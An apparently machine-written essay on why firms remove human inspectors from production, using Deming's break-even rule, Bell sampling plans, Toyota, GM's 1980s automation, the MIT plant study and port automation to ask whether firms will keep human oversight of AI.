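# Trading quality for autonomy: what firms gave up to take people out of production, and what that predicts for human oversight of AI

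## What a human checkpoint does and when removing it pays

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where work waits for a person to inspect, approve or correct it. The manufacturing writer Baudin (2012) noted in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that people in car plants still inspect the paint on car bodies, and that even the best manufacturers test every engine before assembly. Over the past century, firms in manufacturing, logistics and software have removed many such people, sometimes knowing that output would become slower or more faulty. Whether a removal is worthwhile depends on what the person was doing and on a short calculation.

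A paint inspector in a car plant detects scratches and corrects them, either by fixing them or by sending the car back. The inspector also handles exceptions, such as a blemish that the written standard does not cover, and signs off the car, which gives the firm someone to blame if the buyer complains. A person who looks at painted bodies all day also gets to know the process, and may be the first to notice that the scratches started when a fixture changed. According to Baudin, when car makers cut back on inspection in the 1980s, the main purpose of the remaining inspection shifted from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it.

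The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for a person in automated decisions. Several have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of those affected, or keeping a job in existence. Another role is to handle exceptions. In the paper's example, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct the estimate. A person may also take the blame. The paper's example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the confusing navigation system involved.

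Michigan's unemployment agency took people out of some fraud decisions and later had to put them back. Its automated system, MIDAS, accused claimants of fraud and started taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The gap is large, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for a checker. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

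### Gate, audit and halt

A firm can keep a person in a process without having that person look at everything. An **approval gate** is a checkpoint that every item must pass before it goes on. In an **audit by sample**, a person checks some items, often after the fact, and judges the process from them. A person with the **power to halt** doesn't check items but can stop or reverse the process.

Baum and Laux explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that a gate differs in kind from the other two because nothing comes out without the person at it. A process with a stop button runs as before without the person holding it, until something goes wrong. AI researchers call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". Audit by sample belongs with the second, because the chance to correct comes after the output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight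 Work* (2026) calls periodic review "asynchronous" for this reason.

The gate may not be the most effective of the three, although it sounds the strictest. Baum and Laux point out that someone who rubber-stamps every output provides no meaningful oversight, and that a person outside the process who actively monitors it may do better. Monitoring is the hard part of that alternative. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, and a person who learns of a fault too late can't make effective use of the power to halt the process.

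Gates fit badly with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. A firm cannot easily approve every step and keep the speed for which it bought the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction". That seems too strong, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents designed to ask users for approval as they work.

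### The break-even rule

Suppose that a share p of items are faulty, that a checker catches a share d of the faults, that each escaped defect (a fault that passes every check and reaches the customer or the live system) costs the firm L, and that each check costs c. Checking one item then prevents an average loss of p × d × L, and the check pays for itself if

p × d × L > c.

Strictly, L is the extra cost of dealing with a fault late instead of at the check, since repairing it at the check also costs something. L includes only the firm's own costs, not losses to outsiders. The formula covers detection and correction through d. It leaves out exception handling, blame and knowledge of the process, so a firm that values those has to add them separately.

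The rule closely resembles one that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out for parts arriving at a factory. *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, compares the cost of inspecting one part, k₁, with the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part, k₂. If the fraction of bad parts is below k₁/k₂, the factory should inspect none of them, and if it is above, the factory should inspect them all. Inspecting only some is not justified when faults occur independently and at a steady rate, because every part is then equally likely to be bad and a sample gives no information about the rest of the delivery.

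SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind Deming's rule: the factory is dealing with a single kind of part; it tests the finished product before shipping it; a bad part always makes the product fail that test and a good part never does; and there are spares to replace bad parts. Unlike Deming's rule, the break-even rule does not assume that inspection is perfect, which is why it contains d. Both rules assume a steady fault rate, independent faults and known costs. The break-even rule also assumes that every check costs the same, that the checker never rejects good work, and that the firm cares only about its average cost, which is doubtful where a single fault could ruin it.

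The most important difference is that in Deming's factory a final test stands behind the inspector, so a firm can stop inspecting parts without sending more faults to customers. One television maker was testing every incoming circuit at 30 cents each, though only one or two in 10,000 were bad and replacing a bad one later cost just $30. Deming worked out that this wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or about $17.76 on a set with 60 of them, nearly a tenth of the cost of making it. When a firm removes the last check before the customer, L becomes very hard to estimate. Deming thought the theory would still work if one knew the costs, but held that the loss of future business from an unhappy customer can be enormous and is impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but has the same worry, because damage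 to reputation makes up most of the cost. A firm that counts only the losses it can see will set L too low and drop the check too soon.

Imperfect checking can also change whether a checkpoint is worth keeping. In an example that Deming credits to William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, checking a transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 is wrong. Checking breaks even at one error in 2,000, so Deming recommends checking everything. But he also says that the checker may find only half the errors, or two in three at best. If one transaction in 1,000 is wrong and the checker finds half the errors, each check prevents an average loss of 25 cents, equal to its cost.

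### How a better machine can lead to worse output

Suppose a product has a fault rate of 1%, a checker catches 80% of faults, each escaped defect loses the firm $500, and each check costs $3. Judi See gives 80% as the industry average in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. Each check prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4 of loss, so the firm keeps the checker. If better machines then cut the fault rate to 0.5%, each check prevents only $2 of loss but still costs $3, so it pays to remove the checker.

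| | Faults made | Escaped defects | Cost of checking | Loss from escapes | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, checker | 1% | 0.2% | $3.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Old machine, no checker | 1% | 1% | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| New machine, checker | 0.5% | 0.1% | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| New machine, no checker | 0.5% | 0.5% | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Removing the checker gains the firm $1 per item but raises escaped defects from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is two and a half times the rate with the old machine. The firm accepts worse output because the machine has improved, not because anyone is careless or misinformed.

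The jump occurs because each check costs the firm a fixed amount. Checking breaks even at a fault rate of 0.75%, and when the rate slips below that, the firm stops checking altogether and escapes rise from 0.15% to 0.75%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models a worker who reads drafts written by an AI and chooses how long to look, with each extra minute less likely than the last to turn up a fault. In its example, a fault takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. The best policy is to spend less time looking as the AI improves, and to stop when its error rate falls to about 0.85%. Until then, 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault, and a better AI saves the worker time without changing that rate. After that, the escape rate equals the AI's error rate and falls with it, so improving the AI never increases escapes in this model.

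The right picture depends on whether a firm can buy checking by the minute. An inspector's post, or a rule that someone must approve each item, looks more like the fixed price. Even when effort is adjustable, it may not vary smoothly. When Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI drafts and told it the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two close to the break-even point. That was one model given explicit costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

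Both models assume that the firm knows its fault rate. Deming insisted that "no inspection" is not a rule for firms that lack this knowledge, and that a factory should keep records and continue to check a sample of what arrives. This sampling can take a lot of work. Lijo calculates that a firm would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a fault to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is no higher than 0.85%.

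### False alarms, delay and cheap reversal

Checkers also reject good work. In an experiment for the US nuclear weapons programme, See had 82 inspectors examine 140 precision parts. They correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones. On a line where 1% of parts are bad, inspectors like these would throw out about 41 good parts for each bad one. That false-alarm rate is unusually high. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that misses are usually much more common than false alarms in manufacturing. But even a low rate can make a check not worth doing. If each false alarm in the worked example costs $20, a false-alarm rate of just over 5% wipes out the check's $1 net gain with the old machine. A catch rate alone is also poor evidence of a good checker because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity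 under Automation* (2026) notes, if false alarms cost nothing, rejecting everything would catch every error.

Delay adds to c for every item, good or bad. If waiting for the inspector costs $1.50 per item, the check in the example costs $4.50 and is no longer worth doing, even at the old fault rate. The wait matters more as the rest of the process gets faster. Lijo finds that on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, having an expert review every output limits the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times, no matter how quickly the model writes.

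L falls when a fault costs less to reverse. Deming describes a car maker that tests each engine for $20 before joining it to the rest of the drive system. A fault found after that point costs an extra $960, so the test pays if more than one engine in 48 is bad. Deming then supposes that the extra cost is only $500. The break-even rate rises to one bad engine in 25, and a plant with one in 50 saves $10 per engine by stopping the test, even though its engines are no better than before. The effect is stronger in software, where a firm can often undo a faulty change within minutes. In the worked example, cutting L from $500 to $100 reduces the value of the check to 80 cents at the old fault rate. This reasoning applies only if someone notices the fault in time and the harm can be undone, as with a mistaken charge that the firm can refund, but not with an injury.

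### Yield, escapes and speed

"Worse quality" can mean three separate losses. The first is a fall in yield, the share of output that is right the first time, and the firm pays for it in scrap and repairs. Deming gives the example of a car boot with 70 welded seams. A welder who fails on only one seam in 2,100 is doing superbly, yet about one boot in 30 leaks and needs repair. Very few leaking boots leave the factory, so drivers rarely find out about them.

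Escaped defects are faults that get through. Baudin describes how the damage grows the further a fault travels. A bad part disrupts assembly if workers find it there, sends the whole product to a repair area if it shows up at the final test, and may harm a customer if it gets past that. Slower service is a separate problem, because even if every item is perfect, the customer waits longer or the plant handles fewer items an hour.

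These losses can move in opposite directions. In the worked example, yield rose from 99% to 99.5% while more defects escaped to customers, so the firm could truthfully report that its process had improved. Removing an approval gate usually speeds up service, but replacing a worker with a machine may slow it down without adding any faults.

### The question for AI

Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the default for now, and many expected that person to move to a supervising role. One, speaking of the energy industry, described building confidence until "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". When that happens will depend on the cost of checking as well as on error rates. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms this cost may limit the use of AI more than the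 frequency of its errors does. It argues that a tool pays, even if a person reviews everything, when checking an output is much cheaper than producing it, but not when checking costs nearly as much as doing the work.

As AI systems make fewer mistakes, each human check prevents less loss. Unless the cost of checking falls as fast, firms will have a growing reason to remove the checker, even where customers would be better off with one. Will firms keep human oversight of AI under that pressure, and if so, will people approve work before it goes ahead, audit a sample of it, or have the power to halt the system?

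## Factories from the 1920s to the 1990s: sampling, self-stopping machines and plants without workers

In the 1920s engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, looked for a way to inspect fewer parts without losing control of quality. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to work out how to protect the buyer at the least expense by inspecting only a sample of each delivery. The inspector audits only the sampled parts, but the whole delivery still has to pass an approval gate, because the factory can't use any of it until the result is in.

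### How a sampling plan works

Suppose a factory receives parts in deliveries of 1,000. An inspector draws 80 at random. If two or fewer are bad, the factory accepts the whole delivery, and if three or more are bad, it rejects it. If each part has an independent chance p of being bad, the chance that the delivery passes is

(1 − p)⁸⁰ + 80p(1 − p)⁷⁹ + 3,160p²(1 − p)⁷⁸.

The terms are the chances of finding zero, one and two bad parts (there are 3,160 ways to choose two parts out of 80). The figures in the last column of the table hold if the factory inspects every part of a rejected delivery and replaces every bad one it finds.

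| Supplier's fault rate | Chance that a delivery passes | Average fault rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 78% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 57% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 7% | 8% | 0.5% |

A buyer who adopts the plan knows in advance that it will accept 19 in 20 deliveries from a supplier with 1% bad parts. At 2%, nearly four in five still pass. The average fault rate after inspection peaks at about 1.6%, when the supplier's own rate is close to 3%. Above that, deliveries fail so often that full inspection removes most of the bad parts. These figures assume that the inspector never misses a bad part, which See's experiments give good reason to doubt.

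Because full inspection returns when quality slips, the scheme does more than save on wages. Deming's rule, under which a steady supplier deserves full inspection or none, doesn't cover a supplier who may get worse. *Single Sampling and Double Inspection Tables*, which sets out the Bell System's plans, credits them with important cost reductions and substantial improvements in quality. It attributes these gains to the maker's incentive to control the process, since letting quality fall meant paying to screen everything. This is the Bell System's assessment of its own method, but the incentive is easy to see in the table.

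The US Army had another reason to sample. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) points out that some tests destroy the item, so test-firing every shell would leave none to use. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction: Historical Background*, Picatinny Arsenal was sampling by 1934, Bell's engineers joined the Army's work on standards in 1936, and in 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables that the armed services taught in intensive courses.

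The wartime tables were based on an **acceptable quality level**, the average fault rate that the buyer will treat as satisfactory over a continuing series of deliveries. Inspectors examined more items when a fault would matter more, and fewer when the supplier had a good record. After several revisions the scheme became Military Standard 105D. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces the standard's history back to the war. The standard prescribes the 80-part plan above for a delivery of 1,000 parts and an acceptable quality level of 1%.

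Of all the ways to employ fewer inspectors, sampling makes the loss of quality most explicit, because management accepts a known share of faulty goods and writes the number down. The people who choose the number don't always bear the loss. An officer in Washington could set the acceptable share of faulty shells, but soldiers faced the danger of firing them.

### The loom that stopped itself

Sampling limits how many faults get through but does not fix them. In Japan, the inventor Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the Toyota car company, built looms that stopped as soon as a fault occurred. A loom that keeps running after a lengthwise (warp) or crosswise (weft) thread breaks will weave flawed cloth until someone notices. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes devices that halted the loom when either kind of thread broke. One operator could then run several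 looms, because none needed constant watching, and faults such as missing or tangled threads became rarer.

Toyoda's Type G loom of 1924 combined these devices with one that replaced the thread-carrying shuttle while the loom ran at full speed. It had 25 mechanisms for automation, protection and safety, according to the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Non-Stop Shuttle Change Toyoda Automatic Loom, Type G*. AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)* reports that one unskilled worker could supervise 30 to 50 of these looms.

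The cost of watching each loom fell to a thirtieth or less of the cost with one worker per loom, while the share of broken threads caught in time rose. Under the break-even rule, a firm in that position gives up nothing by removing the watchers. The company's history gives no defect rates to show how much the cloth improved, but the claim that it did is believable because a lever that drops when a thread breaks doesn't depend on a worker's attention. The lever detects only broken threads, so it would miss a stain or badly dyed yarn. A person still had to repair the thread and restart the loom.

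Toyota calls this principle *jidoka*, and its car plants extended it to people. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) describes a cord above each work station at the Takaoka plant in Toyota City, which any worker could pull to stop the assembly line. At General Motors' plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, only senior managers could stop the line for anything other than safety. Workers there struggled to attach parts that didn't fit, and defective cars awaiting repair filled an enormous area at the end of the line. Takaoka had almost no repair area. Its line also hardly ever stopped, because staff traced each fault to its cause so that it wouldn't recur.

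The cord lets anyone on the line stop it, but it also changes who does the checking. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, explain that plants using Toyota's methods move responsibility from specialised inspectors to production workers, who need enough training to find the root of a problem. So these plants employ fewer inspectors without doing less inspection. Toyota knowingly put output at risk, because with few spare parts and little repair space to fall back on, a small disruption could stop the whole plant.

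The same book describes a German luxury-car plant where technicians instead corrected the finished cars at the end of the line, which took about a third of all assembly effort. Most cars came off the line with defects, but those that reached customers were very good and had few defects left. The plant needed four times as much labour as the best Japanese plant to make a comparable product.

### General Motors' bet on robots

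Roger Smith, who became chairman of General Motors in 1981, wanted to remove people from the factory entirely where possible. According to the Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, the new plants were supposed to make cars of the highest quality, in greater volume and more cheaply than the competition, so GM expected to save on wages without giving up quality.

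It is uncertain how much GM spent on the attempt. The case study puts the programme at $40–45 billion, including $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) puts the total at $90 billion over ten years. Neither total can be read as spending on robots alone. In 1986 GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 on "the automotive business", which is a much wider category, and Assembly Magazine describes a $40 billion capital programme that included a series of new plants. GM probably spent well below either total on automation alone, though still a huge amount.

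The showpiece was GM's Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985. The Los Angeles Times article *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported plans for 260 robots and 4,500 workers to build 60 luxury cars an hour, so the plant was never meant to run without people. Before the launch, Toyota adviser Susumu Uchikawa warned GM that it was overloading the plant with untested automation and a new workforce at once.

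Uchikawa was right. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) reports that the analyst Maryann Keller saw production lines there stand still for hours while technicians debugged software, and saw computers send wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. In the most famous story, the robots painted one another instead of the cars. An engineer who worked closely with the plant in the late 1980s doubted this in a comment on Lean Blog's article, allowing only that some spray may have landed on other robots. The article itself reproduces an account that GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac factory for repainting and that robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs. GM paid for the repainting, but customers found some of the other faults.

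Like Hamtramck, Buick City in Flint, Michigan, was a disappointment. After GM gutted and refitted the plant, the line averaged ten cars an hour in its first three months, against a capacity of 74. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* reports that the 1986 model ranked near the bottom of the company's quality surveys.

GM came closest to a true "lights-out" factory, one that can run with nobody in it, at its Vanguard axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan. *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) reported that the $52 million project's machining area was fully operational, but that its assembly area had barely reached commissioning and GM had not yet built the system for gathering parts into kits. Someone who visited at about that time recalled, in another comment on Lean Blog, that the lights were on and production was moving "at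 a snail's pace".

The labour savings also fell short. *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, a 1986 Christian Science Monitor article, reported that two of GM's newest and most automated plants employed substantially more people and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories. Robert Lutz, an executive who worked at all three big American car makers, explained that GM had replaced assembly workers with technicians who cost more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation can leave people with harder work than before.

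GM's managers were surprised at first, despite Uchikawa's warning, and then slow to react. By 1985 internal reports showed that four years of heavy spending had not reduced Japan's cost advantage, yet the board went on approving Roger Smith's plans. In 1986 the finance chief observed that capital spending seemed "almost inversely related" to operating profit, and that the $34.7 billion planned for the next few years would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan. Late that year GM dropped its plan to build its next family cars on computer-guided carriers that moved between independent work stations, and went back to an ordinary assembly line. "The software has been a problem," Smith conceded. GM's managers had kept expecting the machines to start working, and none of this looks like a decision to accept worse cars in exchange for fewer workers.

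At Hamtramck, people regained some of their role in production. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, said that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology improved production, but he gave most of the credit to involving employees. From 1989, assembly workers examined new designs before production, and they proposed almost 300 changes to two Cadillac models. IndustryWeek reports that faults per vehicle fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991. The magazine was giving the plant an award, and 1986 was a very bad year to measure from, but flattery is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

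### The low-tech plant that did better

During this period, GM also had a better plant within its own group. In 1984 it opened New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI) with Toyota, which ran production, in a factory at Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that 85% of the workers had been employed at the old plant, where absenteeism had been about 25% and quality among the worst in the company. The same union represented workers at both plants.

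The old plant's first rule was never to stop the line, and a separate department checked quality after production. At NUMMI, workers had to stop the line if they found a quality problem, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*. The share of floor space needed for repairs fell from 12% to 7%. Adler notes that the old plant had 82 industrial engineers to define how people should work, while NUMMI had none and left this to the teams.

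The researcher John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, compared the plants in 1986. Before adjusting for differences between the cars, NUMMI needed 20.8 hours of labour per car, against 43.1 at the old Fremont plant in 1978. *The Machine That Changed the World* adjusts for such differences and compares NUMMI with plants that were running at the same time:

| | Assembly hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
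|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham (1986) | 31 | about 130 |
| NUMMI (1987) | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota Takaoka (1986) | 16 | 45 |

The Christian Science Monitor called NUMMI "relatively 'low tech'" and reported that it had the best quality and productivity of any GM plant in the United States. In 1987 GM's senior leaders received a report on the plant's methods. According to Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), the report was meant to determine whether the system could work elsewhere in the company, and the answer was clearly yes.

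NUMMI had advantages other than its methods. Toyota had designed the car to be easy to build and had already made it in Japan. Many of the workers had been unemployed for a long time and feared that the plant would close again. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, agreed that this made them more receptive, but argued that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without improving, because their management never changed. Quality also fell temporarily after NUMMI switched to a new model with parts from several new American suppliers. Buyers reported 117 problems per 100 cars in 1989 and 145 in 1990, slightly worse than the industry average, before the figure returned to 117 in 1991.

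Framingham also makes the contrast look larger than it was across the industry, because it turned out to be the worst American-owned plant. A fair test of automation needed many more factories.

### What the MIT study found

Krafcik's comparison grew into the International Assembly Plant Study, part of the International Motor Vehicle Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1990, 70 plants belonging to 24 companies had answered its survey. MacDuffie and Pil describe its performance measures in *The International Assembly Plant Study*. Labour hours included managers and technicians as well as line workers, so a firm couldn't improve its score by replacing assemblers with engineers. The researchers adjusted for the size of the car, its optional equipment and how much of the work the plant did itself. They measured quality with a survey of American buyers who had owned their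 cars for three months, counting only faults that an assembly plant can control, such as bad paint, water leaks and rattles. For plants that didn't sell in the United States, they estimated an equivalent from company data and other markets.

MacDuffie and Krafcik analysed 62 mass-market plants, with defect data for 46 of them. They measured automation as the percentage of direct production steps that machines performed. A second score captured how closely a plant resembled Toyota's system, which researchers at MIT called "lean production". It rewarded small stocks and repair areas, teamwork, training, and production workers who inspected their own work. Splitting the sample at the average of each score gave four groups:

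| | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation, traditional | 41 | 104 |
| Low automation, lean | 35 | 73 |
| High automation, traditional | 30 | 79 |
| High automation, lean | 22 | 49 |

Highly automated plants had fewer defects under either system, which counts against reading Hamtramck as proof that robots make worse cars than people. But automation alone was a weak predictor of quality. Its correlation with defects was −0.41, so it accounted for about a sixth of the variation in defects between plants, while the lean score accounted for about two-fifths. Among traditional plants the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish reliably from chance.

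Machines performed 32% of production steps in the six plants with above-average productivity but below-average quality, and 36% in the six plants that did best on both measures. The two groups differed much more in their average lean scores, which were 35 and 82 out of 100 respectively. *The Machine That Changed the World* also reports that the most automated plant in the world, a European one, needed 70% more labour than the most efficient plant, which had automated much less. Its explanation is that badly organised high-tech plants add about as many technicians as they remove assembly workers, and lose production time when complicated machinery breaks down.

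These data compare different plants at one point in time and don't show what happened when a given plant installed robots. Good management may therefore explain both successful automation and low defects. Very few plants were lean with little automation, so that row of the table is unreliable. The lean score also combines so many practices that nobody can say how much of the difference came from letting workers inspect.

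Critics, among them Karel Williams and colleagues in *Against Lean Production* (1992), disputed whether the study could compare such different factories. MacDuffie and Pil replied that an error of 10 or 20% wouldn't erase the gaps, since Japanese plants in Japan averaged 16.8 hours per car, American-owned plants in North America 24.9 and European-owned plants in Europe 35.3. They seem right that there was a gap, but its cause is less clear. They conceded that they had no good measure of how easy each car was to assemble, and that the one in *The Machine That Changed the World* rested on companies' reputations. Ease of assembly might matter a great deal. When GM compared its plant at Fairfax, Kansas, with a more productive Ford plant, it attributed 41% of the gap to the design of the cars. Fairfax had much more automation, but GM concluded that this played no part in the gap.

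American firms later caught up without removing the workers from their factories. In *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, MacDuffie and Pil report on a second round of the study, which covered 88 plants. By 1993, the three big American car makers' plants averaged 20 labor hours per car and 61 defects per 100 cars, close to the 18.2 hours and 56 defects of Japanese-owned plants in North America.

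### Toyota retreats and Fanuc turns off the lights

*The Machine That Changed the World* predicted that lean plants would automate most of the remaining repetitive assembly work by the end of the century, leaving almost nobody in them but skilled problem solvers. Toyota moved in that direction and then pulled back, according to Takahiro Fujimoto's *The Evolution of a Manufacturing System at Toyota* (1999). Short of workers during Japan's boom of the late 1980s, Toyota opened a highly automated assembly line at its Tahara plant in 1991. The equipment was expensive, and the boom was already ending. On the lines that followed, Toyota chose simpler, cheaper machines that worked alongside people. It pulled back more because of cost than because of bad cars, whereas at Hamtramck the machines often failed at the job itself. Toyota also changed course within a few years. A quarter of a century later,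 Tesla tried heavy automation again, as GM had, in the building that NUMMI had left.

Unmanned production did last at Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls. Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in the magazine *Business 2.0* in 2003 that Fanuc had been running a lights-out factory since 2001. Robots there built about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. The company switched off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

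Those figures cover output and endurance, so they don't show whether the finished robots had more or fewer faults than before. There is no sign that Fanuc knowingly accepted worse robots, and a firm that sells them to other factories would have had a lot to lose by doing so. Fanuc also had an easier task than GM. It was making a narrow range of its own products with machines it had designed and could repair, whereas Hamtramck had to fit thousands of parts to several models using equipment nobody there had yet mastered. Even so, Fanuc had only lengthened the interval between human visits from minutes to weeks, and someone still had to come back after 30 days at most.

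## Ports and mail sorting from the 1990s to 2026

A container terminal moves steel boxes between ships and the trucks and trains that carry them inland. At a conventional terminal, a driver in the cabin of a quay crane lifts each container off the ship, someone else drives it to the storage yard, and a third worker stacks it there with another crane. Clerks at the gate check trucks in and out. A terminal is somewhat harder to automate than a factory, even though the work is repetitive and the site is enclosed, because it has much less control than Fanuc over what arrives. Ships arrive late, some containers have open tops or unusual weights, and fog can block the cameras' view.

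Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023), in *Container Terminal Automation*, date the first automated terminal to 1993, in Rotterdam. They call a terminal semi-automated if machines stack the containers but people still drive them over from the ship, and fully automated if driverless vehicles do that too. Even a fully automated terminal needs people for several jobs:

| Task | Semi-automated terminal | Fully automated terminal |
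|---|---|---|
| Lifting containers on and off the ship | Crane driver, on the crane or at a remote desk | Crane driver, on the crane or at a remote desk |
| Driving them between ship and yard | Drivers | Driverless vehicles |
| Stacking them in the yard | Automated cranes | Automated cranes |
| Securing them on deck ("lashing") | Dockworkers | Dockworkers |
| Dealing with breakdowns and odd containers | People | People |

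The gate is the closest thing a port has to a human checkpoint. At some American terminals, cameras and radio tags now read the details of each truck and container, and a clerk in an office verifies them, so a human check remains. Other terminals have far fewer gate jobs than before. These accounts come from *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. Most of the people interviewed thought automating gates and record-keeping had improved performance, but they disagreed much more about machines that move containers.

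### Cheaper but slower

In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey held a forum with Shanghai's port operator, which was about to open a fully automated terminal. McKinsey also surveyed more than 40 people from ports, equipment suppliers, universities and shipping companies. Respondents reported that automation cut operating costs by 15–35% but also cut productivity by 7–15%. They thought it ought to cut costs by 25–55% and raise productivity by 10–35%.

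An executive at a global port operator told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals averaged in the low 20s of moves an hour, against the high 30s at many conventional terminals. That gap, about 40%, is several times what the survey found. But the executive was comparing an average with "many" terminals, which may have been the better ones, so the gap is safer to treat as a bad case than as the typical one.

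McKinsey estimated that, to justify the investment, a new automated terminal would need operating costs 25% below those of a conventional one, or 10% below with productivity 30% higher. Savings in the survey ranged from well below 25% to above it. Some automated ports earned up to one percentage point less on their capital than the industry norm of about 8%.

These are opinions from a small group, not measurements. But some respondents sold automation equipment, and the co-host had just paid for a great deal of it, so the group seems to have had little reason to make the results look worse than they were.

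### Who pays for a slow crane?

Suppose a ship needs 3,000 moves and has five cranes working on it, so that each crane makes 600.

| | Moves per crane-hour | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional terminal, in the executive's comparison | 37 | 16 hours |
| 7% slower | 34.4 | 17 hours |
| 15% slower | 31.5 | 19 hours |
| Fully automated terminal, in the executive's comparison | 22 | 27 hours |

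The loss here is in speed rather than accuracy. If the survey's fall in productivity applies to crane speed, it delays the ship by one to three hours. The delay would be 11 hours by the executive's figures.

If the berth would otherwise stand empty, the terminal loses little from the lower speed. If another ship is waiting, the terminal bears part of the loss, because a berth in constant use could serve about ten such ships a week at the higher speed but only six at the lower. The shipping line's vessel and crew are tied up for 11 more hours, and the ship must then burn extra fuel to catch up or reach the next port late. The firms waiting for the cargo may lose time too. The terminal keeps whatever it saves on wages, so much of the loss is an external cost that it has little reason to count unless its customers can force it to.

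Shipping lines have some leverage because they set performance targets for terminals and can threaten to leave if a rival port is close enough. A terminal under pressure could put more cranes on the ship. Eight cranes making 22 moves an hour each would finish in about 17 hours, but the terminal would have to pay for three more cranes.

Most of the benefits of a faster port also go to parties other than the terminal operator. McKinsey estimated that using automation and shared data to coordinate everyone who depends on a large port might produce gains of more than $1.5 billion a year, but that terminal operators might directly capture less than a fifth of them. The rest would go to shipping lines, trucking companies, cargo owners and others. An operator that receives so little of the benefit will tend to spend too little on speed, whether it employs people or machines.

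### Why the machines were slower

Some terminals had problems that more equipment could fix. TraPac's terminal in Los Angeles planned for 27 crane moves an hour but at first managed only 20, because it had too few vehicles to take containers away from the cranes. In Rotterdam, APM Terminals acknowledged that its new automated terminal had been less productive than its older conventional one. The company blamed the new site's small size and said people were still doing some work it had meant to automate.

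Other causes may be harder to remove. An anonymous manager quoted by Knatz and colleagues said that quay cranes run from a control room take 20–30% longer per cycle than cranes with the driver on board. That means 17–23% fewer moves an hour, even though a person still operates the crane. The manager gave no reason, but a few of GAO's interviewees said that rain or fog can obscure a camera's view when a driver in the cabin could still see.

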